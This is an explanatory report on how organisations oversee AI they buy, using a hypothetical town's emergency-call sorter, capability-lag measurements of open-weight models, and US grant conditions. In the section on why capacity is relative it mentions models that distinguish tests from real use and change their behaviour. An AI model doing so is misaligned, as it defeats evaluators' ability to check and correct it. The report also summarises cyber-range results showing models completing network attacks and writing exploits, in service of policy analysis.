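# How AI capability spreads to agencies, firms and states that cannot audit it

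## What it takes to oversee an AI system

Overseeing an AI system means finding out how it behaves and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, somebody has to hold the job, with training for it and a place in the organisation.

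Many organisations that use AI did not build it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. They buy from vendors, which may in turn rely on another company's model. The buyer then has to oversee a product whose workings it cannot see and whose makers may not answer its questions. To do this, it needs oversight capacity, meaning the staff, skill, access, money and authority to know what an AI system does, test it, monitor it in use and stop it. An oversight gap is the shortfall between the checking a system's use requires and what its user can do.

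### Models, systems and the supply chain

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters, or weights, are numbers adjusted during training, often billions of them, and the architecture is the pattern of calculation that uses them. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, which include at least an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, and usually also standing instructions, filters and connections to databases or telephones. The distinction between model and system can affect who is held responsible for harmful output. The paper describes a Chinese case over a chatbot application, AlienChat, in which the court attributed obscene output to the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited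 it.

The organisation that develops a model or first offers it to others is its provider. An agency, firm or state that uses AI capability from someone else is a recipient. Intermediaries, such as software vendors, cloud hosts, grant-makers and resellers, may operate between them. EU law uses "provider" more broadly. In the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that commissions a system and markets it under its own name also counts as a provider, so a vendor we call an intermediary can also be a provider under EU law.

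Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A provider can offer any model through hosted access, where the model runs on someone else's computers and the user reaches it through an app or an API (a programming interface). It can also release open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change it. Providers commonly add safeguards, such as training, filters and account checks, that aim to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. These safeguards are not evidence that the model does a particular job well, which is much of what a recipient has to find out.

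### A town and a national agency

A hypothetical town of 8,000 people has a clerk who handles both purchasing and payroll, a police chief, two dispatchers on each shift and no technical staff. Its size is ordinary in Pennsylvania, where nearly 90 per cent of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026, *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*). The town buys a tool that listens to emergency calls and sorts them by urgency. The vendor built the tool around another company's model, which the tool calls through an API.

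The town has a decent reason to want automatic call sorting. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes how every call waits in the same queue, regardless of urgency, when calls surge and staff are short. Automatic sorting frees dispatchers for callers in distress. In Route Fifty's *AI helps dispatch centers do more with less, El Paso official says* (2025), officials credited a voice agent with helping to cut nonemergency calls to the emergency line by an average of 5,250 a month.

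US federal rules give some idea of what a national agency would have available if it bought the same tool. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, binds federal agencies but not towns. It presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical emergency services, and it requires a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI. Those practices and the town's problems fall under five tasks, each with its own needs.

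| Task | Staff | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which systems are in use | Someone to keep a list and recognise AI in a software update | Purchase records, vendors' release notes, candid colleagues | To make every department report |
| Testing before use | Someone who can design a test and read the result | The tool before purchase, and past cases with known answers | To delay or refuse a purchase |
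| Monitoring in use | Someone with hours set aside for it | Logs, and news of what happened afterwards | To obtain records from the vendor and other agencies |
| Correcting or stopping | Someone on duty who can recognise a failure, and people able to work without the tool | Controls, an off switch, a vendor who picks up the phone | To switch off without first asking permission |
| Answering to someone outside | A record-keeper inside and a competent reviewer outside | For the reviewer: documents, test results, the system | For the reviewer: to demand answers and publish findings |

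In a large agency, keeping a list of AI uses is mostly clerical work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires federal agencies to record each use of AI from planning to retirement, including AI inside other software and AI that a third party developed. A chief AI officer maintains the list. In the town, the job falls to the clerk, who will know about the call sorter if the council votes to buy it. But the tool may instead arrive as a new feature in dispatch software the town already pays for, and Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors introducing AI under existing contracts in this way. Cities also let employees make purchases below a price threshold at their own discretion, and one IT leader said it was hard to know about these until afterwards. Some staff use AI through personal accounts, which leaves no purchase record. *Challenges to the Monitoring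 of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US standards institute NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), includes this difficulty.

Testing before use should include local evaluation, in which the system is tested on the recipient's own data and under its own conditions as well as the vendor's. The vendor may have measured accuracy on recordings from large cities, while the town's callers give directions by the names of farms. Under OMB's memorandum, agencies that cannot see inside the model can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The town could in principle do either, but the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could try systems behind a vendor's paywall, and vendors often refused to break accuracy down by demographic group. The figures that cities did receive were hard to use. One privacy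 specialist said of the performance numbers her department collects, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

Even a clerk with a statistics degree would struggle to test the tool, because the town gets so few calls. Suppose it takes 12 emergency calls a day, one in ten of them urgent, and the tool wrongly marks one urgent call in a hundred as able to wait. A month's trial would include about 36 urgent calls. The tool would have about a 70 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 36) of sorting them all correctly, so the trial would probably reveal no errors of this kind. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a hundred, the town would need about 300 urgent calls in a row without a mistake, which would take at least eight months. A national agency with 5,000 calls a day and the same share of urgent ones would receive that many within a day. Old recordings would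 shorten the town's wait, provided it had kept them and someone had time to mark the right answer on each.

A clean test does not guarantee that a system will work well in use, either. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues point out that most testing before release happens in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Callers and software also change. The hard part of overseeing a call sorter is finding out about its mistakes. A dispatcher sees at once when the tool puts a noise complaint at the top of the queue, but a heart attack at the bottom looks like any other waiting call until the ambulance crew or the hospital reports back and somebody matches the report to the call. Larger agencies also struggle to check results. According to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026), staff at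 the city's fire department can review only a small percentage of medical calls, and the department at first used its AI tool solely to check calls that were already over. That is a cautious way to begin, but someone still has to read the results. In one of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study, the vendor of a gunshot detector supplied no performance evaluations and no advice on how to assess it, so employees devised their own measures, which nobody in the town would be able to do.

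Gaube and colleagues argue that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn of an illusion of control where people have responsibility for preventing harm but no power to do it. A dispatcher who is officially "in the loop" but cannot reorder the queue is in that position. OMB requires agencies to have a fail-safe where practicable and to discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, although a chief AI officer can waive some of those practices in writing. A town's ability to intervene depends more on its contract. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that it was entitled to five support calls, and others could not disable AI features inside software they needed. If the town switches the tool off, two dispatchers have to answer every call in order, which works only if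 the council has not cut a shift to pay for the tool.

The town can also reduce the oversight it needs by limiting what the tool does. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) reports that AI triage of crash calls in New Orleans starts only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The dispatch centre in Port Angeles, Washington, uses a voice system mainly for nonemergency calls, Route Fifty reports, and the system transfers a caller to a person when it detects certain words or a tone of voice that suggests danger. Such limits leave some risk, since a person near the crash may be calling about a stroke, but there are far fewer decisions to check.

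The last task is answering to someone outside. The main tool for this is the audit, in which someone able to report their findings checks a system against stated criteria. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that courts cannot do this alone because they can verify that an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not that the documents are accurate. It proposes audit units within agencies, backed by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, but concedes that those bodies would need more technical capacity. OMB's memorandum calls for an independent reviewer, though one inside the agency, and for human review and a chance to appeal for people affected by a decision. The town answers to its council, its voters and perhaps a court. A resident whose ambulance came late can complain to any of them, but will not know to ask about the software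 unless the town has disclosed it.

The EU's AI Act would class the town's tool as high-risk, because its annex of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", so a town without such a person would have to hire or borrow one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, and a vendor's notice, RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, gives December 2027 as the new date for these duties.

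### Incapacity, unwillingness and misuse

A town that does none of this may be unable to, or may not care to, and the remedies differ. Money, a skilled employee and access to the tool will improve the checking of a body that wants to check, but will do little for one that would rather not know. Misuse is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes it from malfunction. ASIS International's summary of the report defines misuse as intentionally using an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes. Nobody intends the harm when the call sorter fails unnoticed, but a police chief who searches its recordings to follow a political rival is misusing it, and extra technical staff under the chief's command could make that misuse worse.

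Real cases mix inability with unwillingness. In some cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards, because the employees who reviewed AI had no power to block them. Whoever approved those purchases may have been unwilling to enforce the standards. When a city asks for basic facts and the vendor refuses, citing intellectual property, the vendor's unwillingness leaves the city unable to oversee the system. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also said that organisations may choose not to monitor because of the cost, which is hard to distinguish from outside from being unable to afford it. How an organisation responds to an offer of free help is probably the best clue to whether it is unable or unwilling.

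### Why capacity is relative

An organisation can have enough capacity to oversee one system and far too little to oversee another. Suppose the town clerk keeps a spreadsheet that predicts how many dispatchers a holiday weekend needs. The clerk can open any cell, read the formula and change a number to see its effect, and the same inputs always give the same answer. (OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules.) The call sorter has no formula to read, but it makes one judgment per call, and a dispatcher can disagree with it. An autonomous agent, a system that pursues a goal through a chain of actions using other software, is much harder to follow. It might take the call, send an ambulance, divert a second one and update the records. To find out why the second ambulance was late, someone would have to reconstruct the whole chain.

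Public bodies often review technology only at set points, which suits conventional software better than AI agents. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. Compliance units in these agencies stepped in when particular events occurred, such as a new project or the use of a new kind of data, and oversight generally did not continue after they gave approval. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents trigger such events too often for this approach to work, so the departments using them would have to supervise them continuously. All six interviewees came from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so the study cannot establish how common the pattern is. The argument is still plausible, because a single approval is weak evidence about a system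 that may act differently next month.

The national agency would also reach a limit, though later than the town. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This weakens testing by anyone, including the providers of frontier models. A gap can also open without any change in the recipient. If the vendor ships an update that lets the call sorter send ambulances by itself, a town that could only just oversee the system before may no longer be able to.

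Researchers who study catastrophic risk care about these gaps in oversight because of the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model that others can obtain. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A year is little time for a town to find a technician, let alone for a state to build a testing institute. If some frontier capabilities are dangerous, through misuse or through failures that nobody nearby can detect, careful testing by the first developer protects only some of the places that end up using them. How such gaps might add up to large-scale harm is contested, but the concern already shapes policy advice. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* notes that the 2026 safety report calls for building institutional capacity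 to respond to novel threats.

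## Why capability spreads, and how quickly

How long a capability stays with its first developer depends on how fast the cost of reproducing it falls and on whether anyone who has it lets others use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of these costs to explain how the richest developers can keep their lead while their discoveries spread.

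### A model of falling costs

Pilz and colleagues model a developer who spends i dollars on compute, the computation used to train an AI model. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i). The efficiency of the algorithms, f_a, determines how much performance those operations produce, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). They use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. A capability is what an AI model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and they assume that it appears once performance passes some level.

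As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of AI performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve shifts, with the access effect as the horizontal shift and the performance effect as the vertical one.

Suppose that a dollar buys one unit of compute, and that a model's score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the units that went into it. A laboratory that spends $100 million gets a model that scores 80. Over two years, the price of chips halves and algorithms become five times as efficient, so a dollar does what ten dollars did. The laboratory can now get a score of 90 for the same money, and a score of 80 costs $10 million. If this pace continues and some dangerous capability needs a score of 85, developers with different fixed budgets will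 reach it years apart.

| Developer | Budget | Score at the start | Score after two years | Reaches 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $100 million | 80 | 90 | After 1 year |
| Software firm | $1 million | 60 | 70 | After 5 years |
| Lone researcher | $10,000 | 40 | 50 | After 9 years |

Real costs have fallen even faster than this in one well-studied case. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that every nine months better algorithms halved the compute this task needs. Together, those rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 over four years, from $1,000 to about $6, so the two trends account for most of the drop. The evidence for language models is rougher.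 GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

### Why a lead does not stop the spread

Every developer in the table gains ten points every two years, so the laboratory's lead never shrinks. The lone researcher still gains the dangerous capability on reaching 85, even though the laboratory is at 125 by then. The delay depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the speed of improvement. If the value of a dollar grows by a factor g each year, a developer with a budget R times smaller reaches the same performance log R / log g years later, whatever the shape of the performance curve. In the example, a developer with a hundredth of the budget is four years behind, and one with a tenth is two years behind.

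Leading developers have raised their budgets, which lengthens the delay. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, some twenty times as much as GPT-3. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors, although a developer that doesn't test rigorously may not notice one until after release. Specialised tools are an exception, because a small developer could easily be the first to build a dangerous one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon.

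Performance ceilings let the followers catch up. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now improves them very little. If scores above 90 brought no further benefit in the example, the laboratory would hit the ceiling in year two, the firm in year six and the researcher in year ten, when all three would be level. This is good for most purposes, because a small hospital can eventually have a transcription tool as good as anyone's. If the capability is dangerous, however, defenders can no longer count on having the better model. Pilz and colleagues point out that a rich defender could still run more copies, but they doubt that this would be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

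The curves in the paper are illustrations, not estimates of real slopes. The basic model also assumes that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, an assumption the paper later relaxes. The town with the call sorter will never train a model, but it can use a frontier model through an API on the day the provider offers it, on the provider's terms. Someone who wants the capability without those terms has to wait until a developer publishes weights that match it, and most attempts to measure the capability lag are about that wait.

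### Measuring the lag

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own figures showed it performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI scores models using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability matches difficulty and approaches one as capability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), giving equal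 weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI then plots the scores against release dates and fits a trend line to each country's successive record-holders to express the gap between countries in months.

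Critics attacked both CAISI and its tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and compared CAISI's chart of a widening gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. In a forum thread titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter correctly noted that two of the largest differences came from benchmarks CAISI had built itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, and 32 against 71 on a set of hacking puzzles. The two models were within a few points of each other in mathematics.

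CAISI can answer some of these objections reasonably well. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own science scores to rule out a faulty set-up. DeepSeek's model also did badly on a non-public reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation wrote without CAISI's involvement, scoring 46 per cent against 79. Private tests are useful because a developer can tune a model to public ones. The weighting is harder to defend because it is a matter of choice. CAISI counts mathematics as heavily as hacking, and somebody who cares mainly about cyberattacks would want an estimate in months that gave hacking more weight.

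CAISI's next major result fits poorly with the idea that it set out to flatter American companies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so GLM-5.2 was probably even less far behind what an ordinary customer could get from them.

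The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack through a long series of steps. Overall, AISI estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

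### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, and for a week or two China's lag behind the United States seemed to have vanished. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead*, declared that America no longer had a commanding lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

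Whether Moonshot's K3 had caught up with American models depends on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag using two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 scored between two American models released 1.2 and 1.6 months earlier. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, a preliminary score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 is good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index uses item response theory, as CAISI does, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

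The two governments' institutes then tested K3 on hacking together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It produced none of the most severe type of exploit in 41 attempts, against an average of 20 for the leaders. K3 had not caught up, but it did complete the whole network attack once in ten tries, which is worrying in a downloadable model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the general lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. K3's results justified cutting the old eight-month estimate by a few months, but the people who cut it to weeks were relying on the tests on which it did best.

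Measurements have continued through the autumn. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between a publicly available closed model first matching an open-weight model's score on a general index and the open-weight model's weights becoming public. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes attacks on three new ranges with stronger defences.

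| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind the closed frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months, as of October | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | 4–5 months (level with a model from June) | AISI |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release | Raschka |

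Some of the disagreement is about which end date to use when measuring the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in November only because 29 days passed without a better open model, and Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 also counts up to the time of writing. Cyber results may reflect a developer's decisions as well as its abilities. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing exploits before publishing the weights.

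It is hard to find a steady trend in these estimates. Raschka's method gives a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and the autumn figures fall on either side of these. AISI thinks the cyber gap has broadly held since July, while open models have become better at hacking. Even a constant five-month lag is a concern if the capabilities that spread are more dangerous each time.

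All these figures compare an open model with an earlier closed model that it matches. Estimating how long a capability that appeared this week will take to spread requires a forecast. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model released in April with exceptional hacking skills, in March 2027, 11 months after its release. For cyber skills, that now looks too slow. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models and has an interest in the finding. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165, but warn that some scores rest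 on few tests. These scores suggest that the open model had acquired the same kind of skill at a slightly lower level. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

The gap in compute alone would predict a longer lag than the two to eight months measured. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. With that sevenfold difference and the ImageNet rates of improvement, the formula above gives a delay of about a year and a half. This estimate is crude, because national totals are not training budgets and language models may improve at a different rate. Still, the shorter measured lag suggests that followers have other advantages. It is easier to follow when somebody else has shown what works, scaling01 argues,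 and some developers train towards the public benchmarks. They may also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing this on an industrial scale, though how much it helped is unknown. The measured lags also exclude the time that closed models are in use only inside the companies that developed them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it.

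### Whether oversight gets cheaper too

The price of using a capability falls along with the price of building it. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to use on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. This gap overstates the trend because the comparison uses advertised prices and Opus was expensive to begin with. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a cheap American model of similar ability, the DeepSeek model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

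There is a good argument that the cost of oversight does not fall as quickly as the price of AI. A developer trains a model once and can copy it for almost nothing, but finding out whether it works in a particular town requires facts from that town. The town with the call sorter needed about 300 urgent calls to show that the tool missed fewer than one in a hundred, and a cheaper model does not reduce that number, which comes from statistics. Suppose that a paramedic at $60 an hour takes ten minutes to decide the right answer for each recording. The check costs $3,000. If the tool costs $6,000 a year, checking is a third of the first year's bill. If the price of the tool drops to $600, checking is five-sixths of the bill, and the council will wonder why the test costs so much more than the tool. The town can reuse the recordings when the vendor updates the model, but a tool that drafts police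 reports would need a new set of answers, and low prices encourage the town to buy more tools.

Testing is also getting harder for well-funded bodies. The leading models now score close to 100 per cent on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, so the results barely separate them. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the network attack on which K3 averaged 17 steps, and AISI has since built harder ranges. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3 before releasing the weights, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, and the model's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

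However, part of the cost of testing is the cost of running the model, which falls as fast for testing as for any other use. An attempt at AISI's cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI already uses AI models to grade answers and an automated system to search for attacks that would hijack an agent. The town could have a cheap model label its 300 recordings and pay the paramedic to check 30 of them, which would cut the bill to about $300. But the labelling model might make the same mistakes as the call sorter, especially if both are built on the same provider's model, and checking 30 recordings might not reveal this. A model also can't find out what happened to a patient if the hospital won't release the records.

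So the argument is strong for local facts and for following up results, but weak for running tests. It also lacks a price history like the one for ImageNet. Evidence against it would have to cover a small recipient's full cost, including staff time. Researchers could plant known errors in a call sorter, give several towns an automated testing kit each year, and record what each town spends per error found. If that figure fell about as fast as the price of the AI tools, with no drop in the share of errors found, the argument would be wrong. The gap could also close without cheaper testing if the tools became reliable enough to need less of it, but confirming that they were reliable would still require testing.

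## Grants and subsidised exports

A grant can make an AI tool free to the user without reducing the cost of checking it. The town's call sorter costs $6,000 a year, and a test costs $3,000. If the grant covers only the sorter, the council still has to pay for the test and may decide not to. If the grant covers both, the town may oversee the sorter better than it would have with its own money. The effect of a grant on oversight therefore depends on what the funder will pay for and what it demands in return.

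### How police money reaches a town

The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, or Byrne JAG, is the leading source of federal justice funding for US states and localities. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the Justice Department, divides the money among the states by population and violent crime, with a guaranteed minimum for each, according to its *Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). As a rule, 60 per cent of a state's allocation goes to the state government and 40 per cent to local governments, in proportion to the violent crime they report. If a town's share is less than $10,000, the bureau gives it to the state, which must spend it on such towns or on the state police who serve them.

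Suppose a state's local governments are due a total of $4 million and report 40,000 violent crimes a year, or $100 per crime. A town of 8,000 people with 20 violent crimes would be due $2,000, which is too little for a direct award. Its police chief instead asks the state agency, which agrees to pay $6,000 for software that drafts police reports.

Each body in this chain checks the spending of the next. The town reports performance figures every quarter, the state monitors the town, and the bureau can review the state's files or visit. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY23 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions* also required states to monitor the "specific outcomes and benefits" of money they passed on, and recipients to collect data on effectiveness in whatever form the department specified. The department could use that power to ask how often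 the software invents a detail, but none of these duties requires anyone to run the software and check its output.

A financial audit would not fill the gap. A "single audit" covers an organisation's accounts and its compliance with grant terms, but federal rules require one only if the organisation spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year. The town probably spends less. If an auditor came anyway, they would check the invoice and confirm that the town followed its purchasing rules, bought the licence for police work and paid within the grant period. The purchase could pass all these checks even if the software was attributing statements to a suspect that they never made. Auditors sample payments, and the software is a single payment regardless of how many thousand reports it writes, so the audit would not include the comparison of drafts with recordings needed to find such errors.

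Auditors can still catch a rigged purchase or a subscription that nobody uses. They could also confirm that an evaluation took place, if the grant required one.

### What police grants require

For some equipment, Byrne JAG already requires a test. The bureau's 2026 rules treat different purchases very differently.

| Purchase | What the recipient needs | What this checks |
|---|---|---|
| Body armour | A vest that has passed federal testing and is on the list of compliant products | The product's performance |
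| Rapid DNA machines for booking stations | A model that the FBI has approved | The product |
| Drones | Prior approval, a model on a cleared list, and privacy and security policies | Mainly the maker's nationality, and the buyer's paperwork |
| Body-worn cameras | A signed certificate that policies on use, data and training exist | The buyer's paperwork |
| Facial recognition | Policies for responsible and lawful use, which the department can ask to see | The buyer's paperwork |

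The bureau also lists gunfire detectors among the items JAG money can buy, with no condition specific to them. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study received no performance evaluation from the vendor of this kind of product.

Body armour is an encouraging precedent because the buyer has so little to do. A federal institute runs the testing programme, and a police chief only has to look up the vest. Facial recognition could work partly in the same way, since NIST already measures the error rates of algorithms that developers submit, and the bureau could require a published score. But unlike a vest, which stops a bullet equally well in any town, facial recognition varies in accuracy with local cameras, lighting and the photographs in the police database. A list would rule out bad algorithms, but the recipient would still need a local evaluation.

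The other big police programmes emphasise spending just as much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs the Urban Area Security Initiative for cities at high risk of terrorism. The money goes through the states, which must make at least 80 per cent of it available to local bodies within 45 days. Cities choose from a federal list of the types of equipment that the grant can cover, but a listing isn't evidence that a particular AI product works. The Justice Department's community policing office has given cities over $20 billion in COPS grants in three decades. Much of it has gone on hiring officers, according to Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is linking public safety money to immigration enforcement* (2026).

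The Model Cities Initiative of 2026 is more openly about technology. It offers about $300 million to between two and four midsize cities, an average of $75 million to $150 million each, which they can spend on drones and AI. The Justice Department's leaders review the applications themselves instead of using the usual peer review. Amy Solomon, a former head of the department's grants office, called this "highly unusual and especially concerning" in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. Peer reviewers sometimes include outside specialists, who would be the most likely to ask how a city planned to test what it bought. When the department announced the initiative in June, it had not published all of its auditing and transparency requirements for the technology, according to Biometric Update's *US DoJ ‘Model Cities’ initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities*.

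The department could easily add an evaluation requirement here. It is using cooperative agreements, which allow it "substantial involvement" in each project, and it will have at most four recipients. One per cent of the budget, $3 million, would pay for a thousand tests at the town's price of $3,000.

### The record of grant conditions

Grant conditions can go much further than requiring a written policy. The FY23 JAG conditions banned the use of federal money for some police equipment and required recipients to put controls in place before buying other listed items. President Obama had introduced similar controls in 2015. Police forces that wanted listed equipment needed training, records of its use in significant incidents and the consent of a local civilian body, so somebody outside the force had to answer for the purchase. President Trump dropped the controls in 2017, President Biden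 revived them in 2022, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so neither version lasted three years. An AI testing scheme that rested on a president's order could easily be revoked before it had tested many systems.

The 2026 conditions concern immigration. Byrne JAG will not fund any activity "at any tier" that hinders the enforcement of federal immigration law, which includes refusing federal agents access or ignoring their requests. Model Cities has a similar rule, and COPS gives priority to places that cooperate. The phrase "at any tier" means the rule covers towns as well as states. A funder that can hold a small police force accountable for its dealings with immigration agents could also hold it accountable for its software.

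It is less certain that the department could do so lawfully. Trump's first administration also tied JAG money to immigration enforcement, and several federal appeals courts held that Congress had not authorised the department to do this, though the appeals court in New York disagreed. A rule about testing AI would be more closely related to a grant that buys AI, but it could meet the same objection in a programme like JAG, where a statutory formula fixes each share. Congress could settle the matter by writing the rule itself. In competitive programmes, the department already chooses between applicants, so it could prefer those with a plan for testing.

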